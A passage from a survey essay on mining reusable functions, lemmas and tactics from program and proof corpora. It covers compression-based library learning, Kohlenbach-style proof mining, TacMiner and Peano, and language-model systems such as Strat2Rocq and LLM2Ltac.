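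The bigger practical limit is that an expert has to write the equations, between 7 and 17 for each drawing collection. People can do this for arithmetic or geometry, but a corpus of research proofs uses far more equivalences than anyone is likely to list. The method does work in new subjects when someone supplies the rules. For example, *Library learning with e-graphs on jazz harmony* (2026) adapts babble to derivations of jazz harmony.

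### Libraries from AI-written code

Ordinary software is harder to compress than programs in these small languages. *Leroy* (2024) extends Stitch to Python, but it evaluates only compression and leaves readability for later work. Language models are another option because they can rewrite code without a list of equations. In systems such as TroVE and LEGO-Prover, a model builds its own library while it works on problems.

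*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept the compression objective and used a language model to propose the functions. Its method, Librarian, groups programs with similar descriptions, uses a model to generate eight joint rewrites of each group, and discards any rewrite that passes fewer tests than the original code. From the rest, it picks the one with the shortest description length, measured with a second language model. Code takes fewer bits when that model can predict it better.

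They chose this measure over a count of symbols because the shortest program can be unreadable. They cite Perl golf, in which programmers compete to write the shortest working program and produce famously incomprehensible code.

Librarian cut the description length of human-written competition programs by 47%, and the share of tests passed rose by about 6 percentage points. But the rewritten programs called 38% of the new functions only once. Judged by node count, a function called once is never worth adding. Librarian can still keep one because it ranks whole rewrites, and the rest of the rewrite may score well. Splitting a long program into named parts may also make it easier for the second model to predict.

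The same benchmark includes 262 small repositories written by OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 larger ones written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kovačič and colleagues asked coding agents based on those two models to merge related repositories around a shared library, and even the strongest agents did it poorly. Both models date from early 2025, so this is weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 can do. The benchmark also can't show how much AI-written code naturally has in common, because the researchers deliberately created the overlap by having a model describe a library, list uses for it, and write a program for each use.

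### Frequent trifles and rare ideas

The methods so far assume that a function is worth knowing if it saves a lot of space. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest applying the same standard to mathematics, where an AI agent could rank its new theorems by how much each one compresses the network of proofs. They also want independent checks on the choice, including human judgment.

The compression objective can favor a trivial function over a clever one. Suppose the programs in a corpus add one in 1,000 places, and two of them solve hard problems with the same clever 100-node construction. Defining a function for `(+ x 1)` takes three nodes and saves one node per use, for a net saving of 997. Naming the construction saves only 98 nodes, because two copies take 200 nodes while one definition and two calls take 102. The objective scores adding one about ten times as high as the clever construction.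 If the construction solved only one problem, naming it would make the corpus longer.

A minimum size for functions would exclude `(+ x 1)`, but long routine passages would still score well, and the construction that appears once would still score below zero. This is a serious problem when learning from a corpus of new proofs, because the most valuable idea may well be one that no other proof uses yet.

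DreamCoder's libraries helped it solve new tasks, which is evidence in favor of compression. But those tasks came from families of similar exercises, where functions that were often useful before are likely to be useful again. A research mathematician, by contrast, reads a proof partly for what makes it different from other proofs.

One way to find rare ideas is to measure something other than frequency. In *Twitch*, Axelrod, Johansson and Smallbone (2026) score a lemma by dividing the total size of its proof by the square of the size of its statement. A lemma with a short statement and a long proof scores high, even if it appears only once. They call this a rough heuristic, and it may not match what a person would find interesting.

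### When a larger library slows the search

A useful library function can still make some problems harder to solve. Suppose a program searches for solutions by trying every sequence of function calls. With 10 functions and a solution six calls long, it has about 10⁶ = 1,000,000 sequences to try. If adding 10 library functions shortens the solution to three calls, the number falls to 20³ = 8,000. If the new functions don't help, the solution still takes six calls and the number rises to 20⁶ = 64,000,000.

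Steven Minton described this as the *utility problem* in 1988. He was working on explanation-based learning, in which a program generalizes from a solved problem and stores the result for later use as a rule or a macro (a ready-made sequence of steps). Each stored item helps with some problems, but the program has to consider it on all of them, so considering the stored items can take more time than they save. Ellis and colleagues point out that DreamCoder has the same weakness in principle. Its neural network compensates by steering the search away from functions that are unlikely to help.

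Twitch runs Stitch on proofs from Twee, a present-day program that proves equations automatically. One of the proofs is about logic with a single operation, f(x, y), which means "not both x and y". The expression f(x, x) therefore means "not x", and it appears repeatedly in the proof. Stitch extracts f(x, x) and f(f(x, y), f(x, y)), which means "x and y", as reusable functions, so it recovers "not" and "and" even though the proof has no symbol for either.

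When Axelrod and colleagues added the definition of "not" as an extra axiom, Twee's time on this problem fell from about 250 seconds to about 10. But adding more than a few such definitions made Twee worse, because it can combine each new axiom with everything else it has derived. They therefore changed the order of Twee's search instead of adding axioms. Twee works through its candidate equations roughly from smallest to largest, and the modified version treats a named pattern as smaller than it is, so the search favors equations that contain the pattern. This cut the time on the example problem only to about 130 seconds, but it let Twee use many patterns at once.

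Twitch also tests each set of patterns before using it. It learns patterns from the proof of an easy problem, proves that problem again with their help, and keeps them only if it finds the second proof sufficiently faster. Then it runs Stitch on the patterns it kept to find what they share, and passes the result to Twee for harder problems in the same field. With patterns from this procedure or from its own failed attempts, Twee proved 12 problems with the highest difficulty rating in TPTP, a standard collection of test problems for provers.

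### Ranking functions by how much they would help

*Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) presents GrowLibm, a tool that looks for mathematical functions that deserve a specialist's attention, rather than trying to compress the corpus. Computers round numbers, so a formula that is correct on paper can give a poor answer. For example, log((1 + x)/(1 − x)) is inaccurate when x is close to 0. This formula appears in many of the map projections in PROJ, a cartography library, sometimes with the fraction upside down. A specialist could write one fast and accurate version for all of them, but someone first has to notice that it is worth the effort.

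GrowLibm builds on Herbie, a program that tries thousands of equivalent versions of a formula to find a faster or more accurate one. It ignores Herbie's final answers and collects candidates from the versions that Herbie tried on the way. In effect, it learns from a trace, so it can propose a function that appears in no finished program. It then scores each candidate as

frequency × urgency ÷ size

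where urgency is the inaccuracy that remains after Herbie has done its best with the candidate. About 96% of candidates had almost no urgency. Most of what came up in the search was therefore something Herbie could already compute accurately, and a specialist's version would have added little accuracy.

GrowLibm proposed 12 functions for three scientific libraries. A student with no experience of such work implemented them, with short instructions from a specialist and help from an AI coding model. With the new functions, Herbie produced formulas that ran up to 2.2 times as fast at the same accuracy. For one PROJ formula, the highest accuracy Herbie could reach rose from 56.0% to 93.5%. Herbie used one of the functions, a power of (x − 1)², 87 times.

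Herbie never used two of the 12 functions, sin(x/y) and cos(x/y), because the accurate versions were far too slow. GrowLibm had ranked them highly on the assumption that a specialist could make any function perfectly accurate in a fifth of the usual computing time. Unlike a count of the nodes in a corpus, a measure of future usefulness depends on such guesses.

GrowLibm has worked only on scientific code from existing libraries, where a computer can measure speed and accuracy. For proofs, the closest equivalent is Twitch's test of whether a prover gets faster. Neither test would detect an idea whose main value is helping people understand a subject.

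## What can be mined from formal proofs?

Logicians use "proof mining" to mean extracting bounds or algorithms from a single proof, while machine-learning researchers use it to mean finding recurring patterns in many proofs. The two fields share few techniques, but both look for content that proofs leave implicit.

### What a proof shows beyond its theorem

In the 1950s, the logician Georg Kreisel asked what we learn from a proof beyond the fact that the theorem is true. Kreisel thought that validity was "only a small part of the significant knowledge contained in the proof", as Ulrich Kohlenbach (2022) recounts in *Kreisel's 'shift of emphasis' and contemporary proof mining*. David Hilbert's school of logicians had built tools for showing that mathematics contains no contradictions. Kreisel proposed using these tools on ordinary proofs to find information that their authors had missed. Kohlenbach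 later turned the idea into a systematic program.

The missing information is often a number. *Proof Mining* (Kohlenbach and Oliva, 2002) calls a theorem incomplete if it leaves such a number open. For example, a theorem that some quantity is positive doesn't give how far above zero it is, and "there are infinitely many primes" doesn't give how far we have to search for the next one.

Euclid's proof does contain an answer, as Powell (2014) shows in *Applications of proof theory in mathematics*. Write p(n) for the nth prime. Multiply the first n primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors are all new. The next prime is therefore no larger than the result:

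p(n+1) ≤ p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n) + 1

This leads to a bound that doesn't depend on the earlier primes, p(n) ≤ 2^(2^(n−1)). It holds for the first prime, since 2 = 2^1. If it holds for the first n primes, their product is at most 2 to the power 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1), which is 2^(2^n − 1). That is half of 2^(2^n), so the product plus 1 is at most 2^(2^n), and the bound holds for the next prime too.

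Leonhard Euler proved the same theorem in 1737 by a different method, and his proof contains different information. For each prime p up to x, the sum 1 + 1/p + 1/p² + … equals p/(p − 1). Multiplying these sums gives the sum of 1/m over every whole number m whose prime factors are all at most x. That includes every whole number up to x, so the product is at least 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/x, which is more than ln x. If there were only finitely many primes, the product would stop growing as x increased, but ln x grows without bound.

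To get a bound from this, suppose there are m primes up to x. The kth prime is at least k + 1, so its factor p/(p − 1) is at most (k + 1)/k. The product is then at most 2/1 × 3/2 × … × (m + 1)/m, which is m + 1. So m + 1 is more than ln x. Setting x = e^n gives m + 1 > n, so there are at least n primes up to e^n, and p(n) ≤ e^n.

| n | nth prime | Bound from Euclid's proof | Bound from Euler's proof |
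|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 65,536 | 148 |
| 10 | 29 | about 10^154 | 22,026 |

Neither bound is good by modern standards. The number of primes up to x is roughly x/ln x, and *The Infinitude of the Primes* describes a bound of Euclid's type as "extremely weak". But Euler's bound is far better than Euclid's, and his method also shows that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + … grows without limit, which doesn't follow from Euclid's bound.

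Kohlenbach and Oliva point out that the complexity of an extracted bound depends on the proof, not on the formal system used to write it down. If two proofs of one theorem give different bounds, they very likely use different arguments. But two quite different arguments can also give the same bound.

### How logicians extract a bound

Euclid's proof is so explicit that anyone can read off the bound. Other proofs are indirect: they show that something exists by deriving a contradiction from its absence. For these, logicians use a *proof interpretation*, a set of rules for translating a formal proof into a calculation. Kohlenbach's program relies on one that Kurt Gödel invented, the functional interpretation. It turns each statement in the proof into a request for a function:

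- "For every n there is a prime p ≥ n" asks for a function that takes n and returns such a prime.
- "If some x satisfies A, then some y satisfies B" asks for a function that turns any such x into a suitable y.
- "If f(x) = 0, then g(x) = 0" asks how close to zero f(x) has to be for g(x) to be within a chosen distance of zero.

The interpretation then goes through the proof step by step. Where the proof uses modus ponens to get B from A and "A implies B", the interpretation applies the function for "A implies B" to the answer for A. By the time it reaches the theorem, it has built the function that the theorem requires.

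The third kind of request has produced new mathematics. A classical theorem states that a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 has only one best approximation among polynomials of a given degree. The theorem does not specify how close two polynomials must be if both are *nearly* best. According to Powell, Kohlenbach in the 1990s extracted explicit answers from proofs of 1907 and 1919 that improved on the bounds mathematicians had found by other means.

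Some theorems guarantee that something exists even though no program can compute it. An increasing sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 must eventually settle down, but in 1949 Ernst Specker constructed a computable sequence for which no program can determine when. Kreisel's solution was to look for something weaker, such as a stretch of ten steps over which the sequence rises by at most 1/4, rather than a point after which it stays within 1/4 forever. Whatever the sequence, at least one of the stretches starting at positions 0, 10, 20 and 30 must qualify, because if the sequence rose by more than 1/4 on each of them, it would rise by more than 1 in total. Kohlenbach notes that Terence Tao later rediscovered this idea independently, with the same example, and called it metastability. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007) gives explicit bounds of this type for a much harder theorem about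 the long-run averages of a changing system.

Proof mining also succeeded with Roth's theorem of 1955. Under this theorem, an irrational number that is a root of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, such as √2, has only finitely many exceptionally good approximations by fractions. The theorem gives no limit on their number. Horst Luckhardt extracted one in the 1980s by logical analysis of a proof, and Enrico Bombieri and Alfred van der Poorten found one independently in 1988 (Kohlenbach's lectures *Proof Mining*, 2016).

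Such successes were rare for a long time. *Perspectives for proof unwinding by programming languages techniques* (2016) lists only a handful between 1951 and 1989 and takes the long gaps as a sign of how hard the early methods were to apply. The work requires a deep understanding of both logic and the relevant branch of mathematics, according to *Proof Theory* (2017). Kohlenbach and Oliva did their extractions by hand. They wrote that a computer could in principle extract the information from a completely formal proof, but that producing that proof would be the difficult part.

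The Lean versions in OpenAI's October release remove much of that difficulty. But someone still has to decide what information might be implicit in a theorem, and logicians designed these interpretations for simpler formal languages than Lean's.

A bound is also different from a strategy. Kreisel observed that extracting a bound can skip whole parts of a proof, such as the proofs of lemmas that only state that some identity always holds, because they don't affect the bound. He compared this to a physicist who ignores the color of a planet's light when calculating its orbit. But another mathematician may want to reuse a skipped part. The interpretation helps with reuse in a narrower way, because it keeps the overall structure of the proof. A logician who has analyzed a lemma once can therefore reuse that analysis in every other proof that cites the lemma.

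### Recovering a lemma from a proof that has none

Logicians call the use of a lemma a *cut*. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that any proof in basic logic can be rewritten without cuts, although removing them can make it enormously longer. Leitsch's *On proof mining by cut-elimination* treats the removal of lemmas as another way to expose hidden information. One of its examples is Fürstenberg's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which uses ideas from topology, the study of shapes and continuity. Removing the topological lemmas can yield Euclid's argument.

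*Cut introduction* goes in the opposite direction, starting from a proof without lemmas and inventing lemmas that make it shorter. *Towards Algorithmic Cut-Introduction* (Hetzl, Leitsch and Weller, 2012) presented a method for doing this.

Suppose that a property P holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for x, it also holds for x + 1. Without lemmas or induction, a proof that P holds for 9 has to use the second fact nine times. Cut introduction shortens it as follows:

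1. List the values of x that the proof uses: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8.
2. Find a shorter description of the list. Here, we can take 0, 3 and 6, and add 0, 1 or 2 to each. That makes six numbers instead of nine.
3. Turn the description into a lemma. Adding 0, 1 and 2 corresponds to going from P(x) to P(x + 1), P(x + 2) and P(x + 3), so the lemma is "if P(x), then P(x + 3)". The proof uses it at 0, 3 and 6.

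Lemmas save more steps on larger problems. A proof of P(100) can take 20 steps instead of 100 by using ten steps to prove a lemma that gets from P(n) to P(n+10), then applying that lemma ten times.

A prover that went from 0 to 9 one number at a time never used the lemma. As with completing the square, finding the lemma in the output is not evidence that the prover used it.

Both of the logicians' methods work on one proof at a time. A bound depends on the proof it is extracted from, as the two proofs about primes show, and cut introduction looks for repetition within a single list of values. Neither can establish that a step is useful in other proofs, which requires examining many of them.

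### Early searches for common steps

The simplest way to compare many proofs is to treat each one as a list of tactics and look for sequences that occur often. Hazel Duncan did this with proofs from Isabelle's library in her 2007 thesis, *The Use of Data Mining for the Automatic Formation of Tactics*. She chose how much detail of each proof step to keep, searched for frequent sequences, and combined them into larger tactics with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the candidates and keeps the best.

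Gransden's *Boosting Automated Reasoning By Mining Existing Proofs* reports that, on average, a tactic applied to 32% of Duncan's test proofs. A good tactic applied to 51% of them and a bad one to none. These figures measure only whether a tactic can be used, and a tactic can change the goal without bringing the proof closer to completion.

ML4PG, a tool from 2012, used statistics to group similar lemmas. Someone stuck on a proof in Rocq (then called Coq) could ask it for lemmas that resembled the current one, but had to read their proofs to look for a common idea. Gransden notes that the grouping seemed to work best when it compared the goals that arise during a proof instead of the steps.

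*Mining state-based models from proof corpora* describes a method that turns successful proofs into a state machine, a diagram in which arrows show which step can follow which. Unlike a fixed sequence, the diagram can include loops and branches, so it can describe a strategy such as "simplify repeatedly, then finish in one of two ways". In preliminary experiments, the diagrams allowed few sequences that didn't work.

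All three methods learned from successful proofs. Gransden also wanted to include failed attempts, because theorem proving produces many of them and they show where a tactic doesn't help.

### TacMiner: comparing proofs as graphs

A list of tactics is a poor description of a proof because much of the order is arbitrary. Suppose we know A and B, and we also know H1, "A implies C", and H2, "B implies D". We want to prove "C and D". If a and b are the names of the facts A and B, either of these Rocq scripts will work:

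```
Script 1            Script 2
apply H1 in a.      split.
apply H2 in b.      apply H1 in a.
split.              exact a.
exact a.            apply H2 in b.
exact b.            exact b.
```

The first `apply` uses H1 to turn the fact A into C, and the second uses H2 to turn B into D. `split` divides the goal into two, and `exact` closes a goal that matches a known fact. Both scripts contain two instances of the same useful move, deriving a fact and then using it to close a goal. But a program that looks for adjacent steps will find this move only in Script 2, because `apply` never comes just before `exact` in Script 1.

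Xin, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving*, avoid this problem with a *tactic dependence graph*. Each point in the graph is one use of a tactic, and an arrow joins two points if the second step uses something that the first one produced. Labels on the arrows record which output becomes which input. Without the labels, both scripts have this graph:

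```
apply H1 in a --> exact a <-- split --> exact b <-- apply H2 in b
```

The repeated move is now easy to see as an `apply` with an arrow to an `exact`. TacMiner, a tool by Xin and colleagues, can turn this move into a new tactic and replace both occurrences with it, which shortens each script from five steps to three.

TacMiner accepts a repeated piece of a graph as a tactic only if the piece contains every step that lies on a path between two of its own steps, along with all the arrows between its steps. Suppose step 2 needs the result of step 1, and step 3 needs the result of step 2. A tactic made of steps 1 and 3 alone would be invalid because it would have to run both before and after step 2.

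To find the best tactic, TacMiner starts with single steps and adds one connection at a time, using only connections that occur in the corpus. It scores each candidate by the number of steps it would save:

number of uses × (number of steps in the tactic − 1)

The `apply`–`exact` tactic has two steps and four uses in the two scripts, so it scores 4. Like Stitch, TacMiner abandons a candidate when no extension of it could score higher than the best tactic found so far. It then rewrites the corpus using the best tactic and repeats the search until it finds no more.

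TacMiner's score is the compression objective from library learning, except that it leaves out the length of the tactic's definition. TacMiner may therefore keep a two-step tactic that is used twice, even though defining it takes as many steps as it saves.

One of Xin and colleagues' examples comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. The tool can extract a tactic from two proofs, one that a notion of equality is symmetric and one that it is transitive. The tactic unfolds a definition in a known fact and then uses the fact to rewrite the goal. In one of the proofs, other steps come between these two. Using this tactic is a sensible habit for someone writing Rocq proofs, but it is hardly a mathematical idea.

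### How well the mined tactics work

Xin and colleagues tested TacMiner on more than 800 Rocq proofs from a textbook, the CompCert compiler, a library for large numbers, and several logics for reasoning about programs. They compared it with the method of Peano, an earlier system that anti-unifies stretches of its proofs. Peano has its own proof language, so they reimplemented its method for Rocq. Two of TacMiner's developers, Gabriel Poesia and Noah Goodman, also created Peano.

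*Automated Discovery of Tactic Libraries for Interactive Theorem Proving* compares TacMiner with Peano's method by running both on the whole corpus. TacMiner found about 900 tactics, three times as many as Peano's method, and they were longer, with an average of 3.6 steps against 2.4. But they didn't recur more often. TacMiner's tactics were used 2,430 times and Peano's 842 times, which is fewer than three uses per tactic for either method.

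A better test is whether the tactics shorten proofs the tool hasn't seen. When TacMiner learned from 65% of the proofs, its tactics shortened the rest by 26%, compared with 9% for Peano's. The best result, about 37%, was for Hoare logic, a system for proving that programs do what they should. TacMiner did better when it learned from a quarter of the proofs than Peano's method did with 65%.

Xin and colleagues also gave the tactics to Copra, a tool that uses a language model (here, a 2024 version of GPT-4o) to write proofs. For each tactic, the model received the definition and one example of its use.

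| Tactics available to Copra | Theorems proved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Built-in tactics only | 11 (22%) |
| With Peano's tactics | 18 (36%) |
| With TacMiner's tactics | 30 (60%) |

The jump from 22% to 60% shows that mined tactics can help a prover that wasn't used to create them. But the choice of theorems favored TacMiner. Xin and colleagues picked theorems that Copra had partly solved with a smaller budget, and whose known proofs used at least one of TacMiner's tactics after rewriting. They didn't require the same for Peano's tactics. They also don't say whether they excluded these 50 proofs from the corpus that supplied the tactics. The gain on random new theorems would probably be smaller.

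TacMiner can't learn a tactic that inspects the goal before deciding what to do, because the graph contains only the steps someone took, not those they would have taken in other circumstances. It can learn "unfold, then rewrite" but not "if the goal is an equation, unfold and rewrite; otherwise, split it". Xin and colleagues suggest that users merge several tactics into one that chooses between them, which again leaves a person to work out when each tactic applies.

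*PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by storing the situations along with the steps. Its method, described in the paper as proof mining, searches old proofs for places where the goals and assumptions changed in a similar way to the current proof, and passes what it finds to a language model. On proofs about seL4, an operating-system kernel, it raised success rates by up to 26 percentage points over earlier systems, mostly with small or old models. PROMISE does not state the patterns it reuses, so it helps a prover but does not give people a strategy to read. Strat2Rocq and LLM2Ltac, by contrast, use language models to extract strategies in a form that other provers can use.

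### Peano: tactics from a system's own solutions

Peano (Poesia and Goodman, 2022) learned from its own proofs, whereas TacMiner learned from proofs written by people, so Peano's corpus is closer to the AI-written collections of 2026. Its problems came from five sections of Khan Academy's beginning algebra course. The system works with basic rules of algebra and has a finite list of valid moves at each point.

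Existing reinforcement learning methods, in which a program improves by trial and reward, weren't enough for the harder problems, so Poesia and Goodman had the agent look for tactics in the solutions it had already found. For instance, solving x + 5 = 12 from basic rules means subtracting 5 from both sides, regrouping, replacing 5 − 5 with 0, and dropping the 0. The solution to x + 3 = 9 follows the same steps with a 3. Anti-unification replaces the number that differs with a placeholder, which gives a tactic for removing a number from one side of an equation. The agent can then use this tactic as a single step in longer problems. With tactics, it solved all the problems.

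Poesia and Goodman also used the tactics to recover an order for learning algebra. The agent saw the problems in random order during training, but later tactics build on earlier ones, so the problems can be ordered by the tactics used in their solutions. They found that this order agreed significantly with the one Khan Academy's teachers had designed. New agents trained on the problems in the recovered order learned significantly faster.

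Part of the agreement may be unsurprising. Solving 2x + 3 = 7 includes all the work of solving an equation like x + 3 = 7, so almost any measure of length would put the two in the right order. The faster learning is stronger evidence, because it shows that the order was useful as well as familiar. Anyone with a large corpus of AI-written proofs could try using the dependencies between extracted lemmas to decide what to read first.

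Peano also differs from the equation solver, whose neat answers didn't show that it had searched through whole numbers. Once Peano adds a tactic to its list of moves, a log of its moves shows each time it uses the tactic. In those later solutions, a pattern that came from the corpus is part of the system's procedure. Poesia and Goodman built Peano to work this way, so the same can't be assumed of a language model just because its proofs contain the pattern. The tactic also doesn't explain how Peano found its first solutions, which it produced before the tactic existed.

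### Keeping theorems that are hard to prove again

Peano chose its tactics by how much they compressed its solutions, which favors frequent patterns over rare ideas. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a system that chooses differently. It works in propositional logic, which deals with combinations of statements such as "if A, then B". It starts from three axioms and modus ponens, with no human proofs to learn from and no list of problems to solve.

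The system builds a proof by placing axioms on a stack and applying modus ponens to the top two formulas. Proving that A implies A, for example, takes five actions, three to place axioms and two to apply modus ponens. Whenever a single formula remains on the stack, the system has proved a theorem, though often not the one it was trying to prove. It saves this theorem as a future goal and trains a neural network on the actions that led to it, so even a failed attempt can provide training data.

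After each round of training, the system selects theorems for its library in two stages:

1. It discards every theorem that is an instance of another. "(A → B) → (A → B)" goes, because it is "A → A" with "A → B" in place of A. This is the same ordering of patterns that anti-unification uses.
2. It ranks the rest by how hard they are to prove again. If the system has tried to prove a theorem n times and succeeded m times, it estimates the chance of success as (m + 1)/(n + 2). The lowest estimates come first.

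The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate from becoming extreme after only a few attempts. A theorem with no successes in two attempts gets an estimate of 1/4, but one with no successes in 98 attempts gets 1/100 and ranks well ahead of it.

Each theorem in the library then becomes a single action that can replace several others, which helps because an attempt can have at most seven actions. Ota and colleagues ran six rounds, adding 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 theorems, for a library of 38.

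A theorem that the system reached only once, by luck, can rank near the top of this list, while a compression objective would give it no credit. But the ranking depends on counts of failed attempts, which finished proofs don't contain, so someone with only a published corpus couldn't calculate it. The ranking is also specific to one system, since a theorem that is hard for this network may be easy for another.

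The system discovered tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of 30 test problems based on a 1952 logic textbook, which Ota and colleagues had kept out of training. OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, proved about 7 of the 30 at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while their system made more than a million attempts in all, so this wouldn't be a fair contest, and Ota and colleagues don't present it as one.

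More interestingly, the library helped a different kind of system. When Ota and colleagues put the 38 theorems in the prompt, GPT-4o and every version of GPT-5 they tried proved more of the test problems. With only 30 problems, the size of the improvement is uncertain. Propositional logic is also an easy case, since a truth table can settle whether any formula is valid, and they haven't yet tried the method on richer mathematics.

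One of the problems that GPT-5 solved only with the library was A → (¬A → B): if A is true, then anything follows from "not A". It used two of the discovered theorems. The first, ¬A → (A → B), is the same principle with the assumptions in the other order, and a logic student would recognize it at once. The second was

(A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

which is one of the original axioms with an extra assumption, D, that does no work. Ota and colleagues acknowledge that its usefulness isn't obvious at first glance. It saves steps in this proof system, where adding an unused assumption takes effort, but a person who writes proofs in the usual way would have little reason to learn it.

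## Do strategies that language models extract from solutions get reused?

A language model can read a single solution and write down a general method as a lemma, a tactic or an instruction in words. It doesn't need a similar second solution or an expert's list of equations. Some of these extracted methods help provers with new theorems. But other systems accumulated thousands of lemmas and reused almost none of them, and most of their reported gains came from extra computation.

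### Strat2Rocq: from a worded proof to lemmas

In *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*, Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025) aim to give CoqHammer some of a language model's proving ability. CoqHammer searches for Rocq proofs without using a language model and runs on a personal computer, so it suits companies that can't afford to host a large model or can't send confidential code to one.

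An example about monoids shows how the Strat2Rocq system works. A monoid is a set with an operation · for which grouping doesn't matter, and an element 1 that leaves every element unchanged when combined with it. Lists form a monoid, with joining as the operation and the empty list as 1. Powers work as they do for numbers: x⁰ = 1, and xⁿ⁺¹ = x · xⁿ.

1. Strat2Rocq takes a theorem from its training set, here x² = x · x, and asks a language model for a step-by-step proof in words. The prompt includes the relevant definitions and everything that comes before the theorem in its file.
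2. The model writes the proof. One of its steps is that x¹ = x · x⁰ = x · 1.
3. Strat2Rocq asks the model to generalize the steps, state them as Rocq lemmas and prove them. This step becomes the lemma "x¹ = x for every x". If Rocq finds an error, the model gets up to eight rounds to repair it.
4. CoqHammer receives the proved lemmas, along with those already available, when it tries to prove a new theorem.

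The new theorem in this example is x · xⁿ = xⁿ · x. The obvious proof is by induction on n, which CoqHammer can't do. With the new lemma, it can write x as x¹, so the goal becomes x¹ · xⁿ = xⁿ · x¹. Existing theorems turn this into x¹⁺ⁿ = xⁿ⁺¹, which is true because 1 + n = n + 1. The induction is in the proofs of those existing theorems, which the lemma lets CoqHammer use. About 43% of the additional theorems that CoqHammer proved with Strat2Rocq were ones that people had proved by induction.

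Fang and colleagues applied the method to 2,394 theorems from four Rocq projects: the CompCert compiler, the Coq-Art textbook, the general library Ext-Lib, and the VFA course on verified algorithms. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote proofs totaling 8,714 steps, and the system produced 4,583 proved lemmas. The yield ranged from 67 lemmas per 100 steps for Coq-Art to 26 for VFA.

About half the steps produced no lemma, for three main reasons. Sometimes the model's proof in words was wrong. For one theorem, it had to prove that a deliberately bad rule leads to a contradiction. The rule was that if P implies Q, and P is false, then Q is false. (By this rule, since all dogs are animals, a cat isn't an animal.) The model called the rule valid and gave no proof. In other cases the model used a fact in its proof but left it out when asked for lemmas, as it did with n + qn = (1 + q)n in a proof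 about powers. And sometimes the model stated a lemma but couldn't prove it.

To test the lemmas, Fang and colleagues split the theorems into three equal parts and tried to prove the theorems in each part using lemmas from the other two. With these lemmas, CoqHammer proved 998 theorems instead of 880 (13.41% more). An agent that combined a language model with CoqHammer proved 1,457 instead of 1,401 (4.00% more), but on VFA it proved 118 instead of 128.

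None of these theorems was a source of the lemmas, but many came from the same projects as the source theorems. The lemma x¹ = x is useful only in proofs that use this definition of a power.

### LLM2Ltac: testing tactics on other people's proofs

*A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (Fang, Yao and Xiong, 2026) presents LLM2Ltac, a later system from a team that includes two of Strat2Rocq's three developers. LLM2Ltac extracts tactics instead of lemmas, and it starts from human proofs in Rocq's standard library. A language model explains what each step of a proof does, describes the general strategies behind the steps, and then writes those strategies as tactics.

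One source proof, a single line about positive integers in binary, uses induction, simplifies, and leaves the remaining equations to an automatic tactic. A model used this proof to write a tactic that does the same for a goal about any natural number, list or member of another type. The new tactic inspects the goal before it acts, unlike the tactics that TacMiner finds. It later helped CoqHammer prove that two equivalent infinite trees have the same label at the end of any path.

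Most of the tactics the models wrote were useless, so LLM2Ltac filters them. First, Rocq has to accept the tactic. Then LLM2Ltac inserts it at 93,424 positions in proofs from a separate project and counts how often it changes the goal without an error. LLM2Ltac keeps tactics that work at 10% or more of the positions but not at every position, because a tactic that works everywhere usually just gives something a new name. DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed 35,408 tactics. Rocq accepted 13,174, and 2,025 of those passed the second test.

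This filter was effective, though crude, since a tactic can change a goal without making progress on it. On 6,199 theorems from the four projects, CoqHammer proved 1,592 alone, 1,708 with all the tactics, and 1,972 with the filtered ones, a gain of 23.87% over CoqHammer alone. GPT-5.2 supplied nearly three times as many filtered tactics as DeepSeek-V3.2, yet CoqHammer proved slightly fewer theorems with them (1,950). This looks like Minton's utility problem, in which a prover loses time considering stored items that don't help.

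The comparison gives LLM2Ltac some advantage. CoqHammer alone had 20 seconds, while the combined system could call it repeatedly on new subgoals for up to ten minutes per theorem. The run with unfiltered tactics used the same settings and did much worse, so the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Fang and colleagues also reran Strat2Rocq under stricter conditions. It extracted 2,977 lemmas using theorems from the standard library, and CoqHammer then used those lemmas to try to prove theorems in the four other projects. The table gives the number of theorems proved.

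| Project | CoqHammer alone | With Strat2Rocq's lemmas | With LLM2Ltac's tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 1,022 | 1,072 | 1,276 |
| Coq-Art | 411 | 379 | 498 |
| VFA | 80 | 71 | 99 |
| Ext-Lib | 79 | 73 | 99 |
| Total | 1,592 | 1,595 | 1,972 |

Strat2Rocq's gain fell from 13.41% to almost nothing, and on three of the four projects the lemmas made results worse. The researchers had reason to favor their newer method, but they knew the older one well, so they seem unlikely to have reimplemented it carelessly. They suggest that the original gain depended on extracting lemmas from theorems related to the test theorems. If so, Strat2Rocq is useful to people who maintain a large project, but its lemmas don't carry over to other subjects.

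### Proof-Refactor: general lemmas from AI-written proofs

In *Proof-Refactor*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) started from a corpus of AI-written formal proofs, which neither of the previous systems did. They point out that AI provers generally get credit only for a proof that passes, so reusable arguments stay buried in long scripts.

Fu and colleagues' system rewrites a Lean proof in four stages. It picks out promising fragments and turns each into a separate theorem, designs more general lemmas based on them, proves those lemmas, and rewrites the original proof to use them. Claude Opus 4.6 does most of the work in Lean, but Gemini 3.1 Pro helps choose the fragments and design the lemmas. Without Gemini, the average result was worse than the original proofs.

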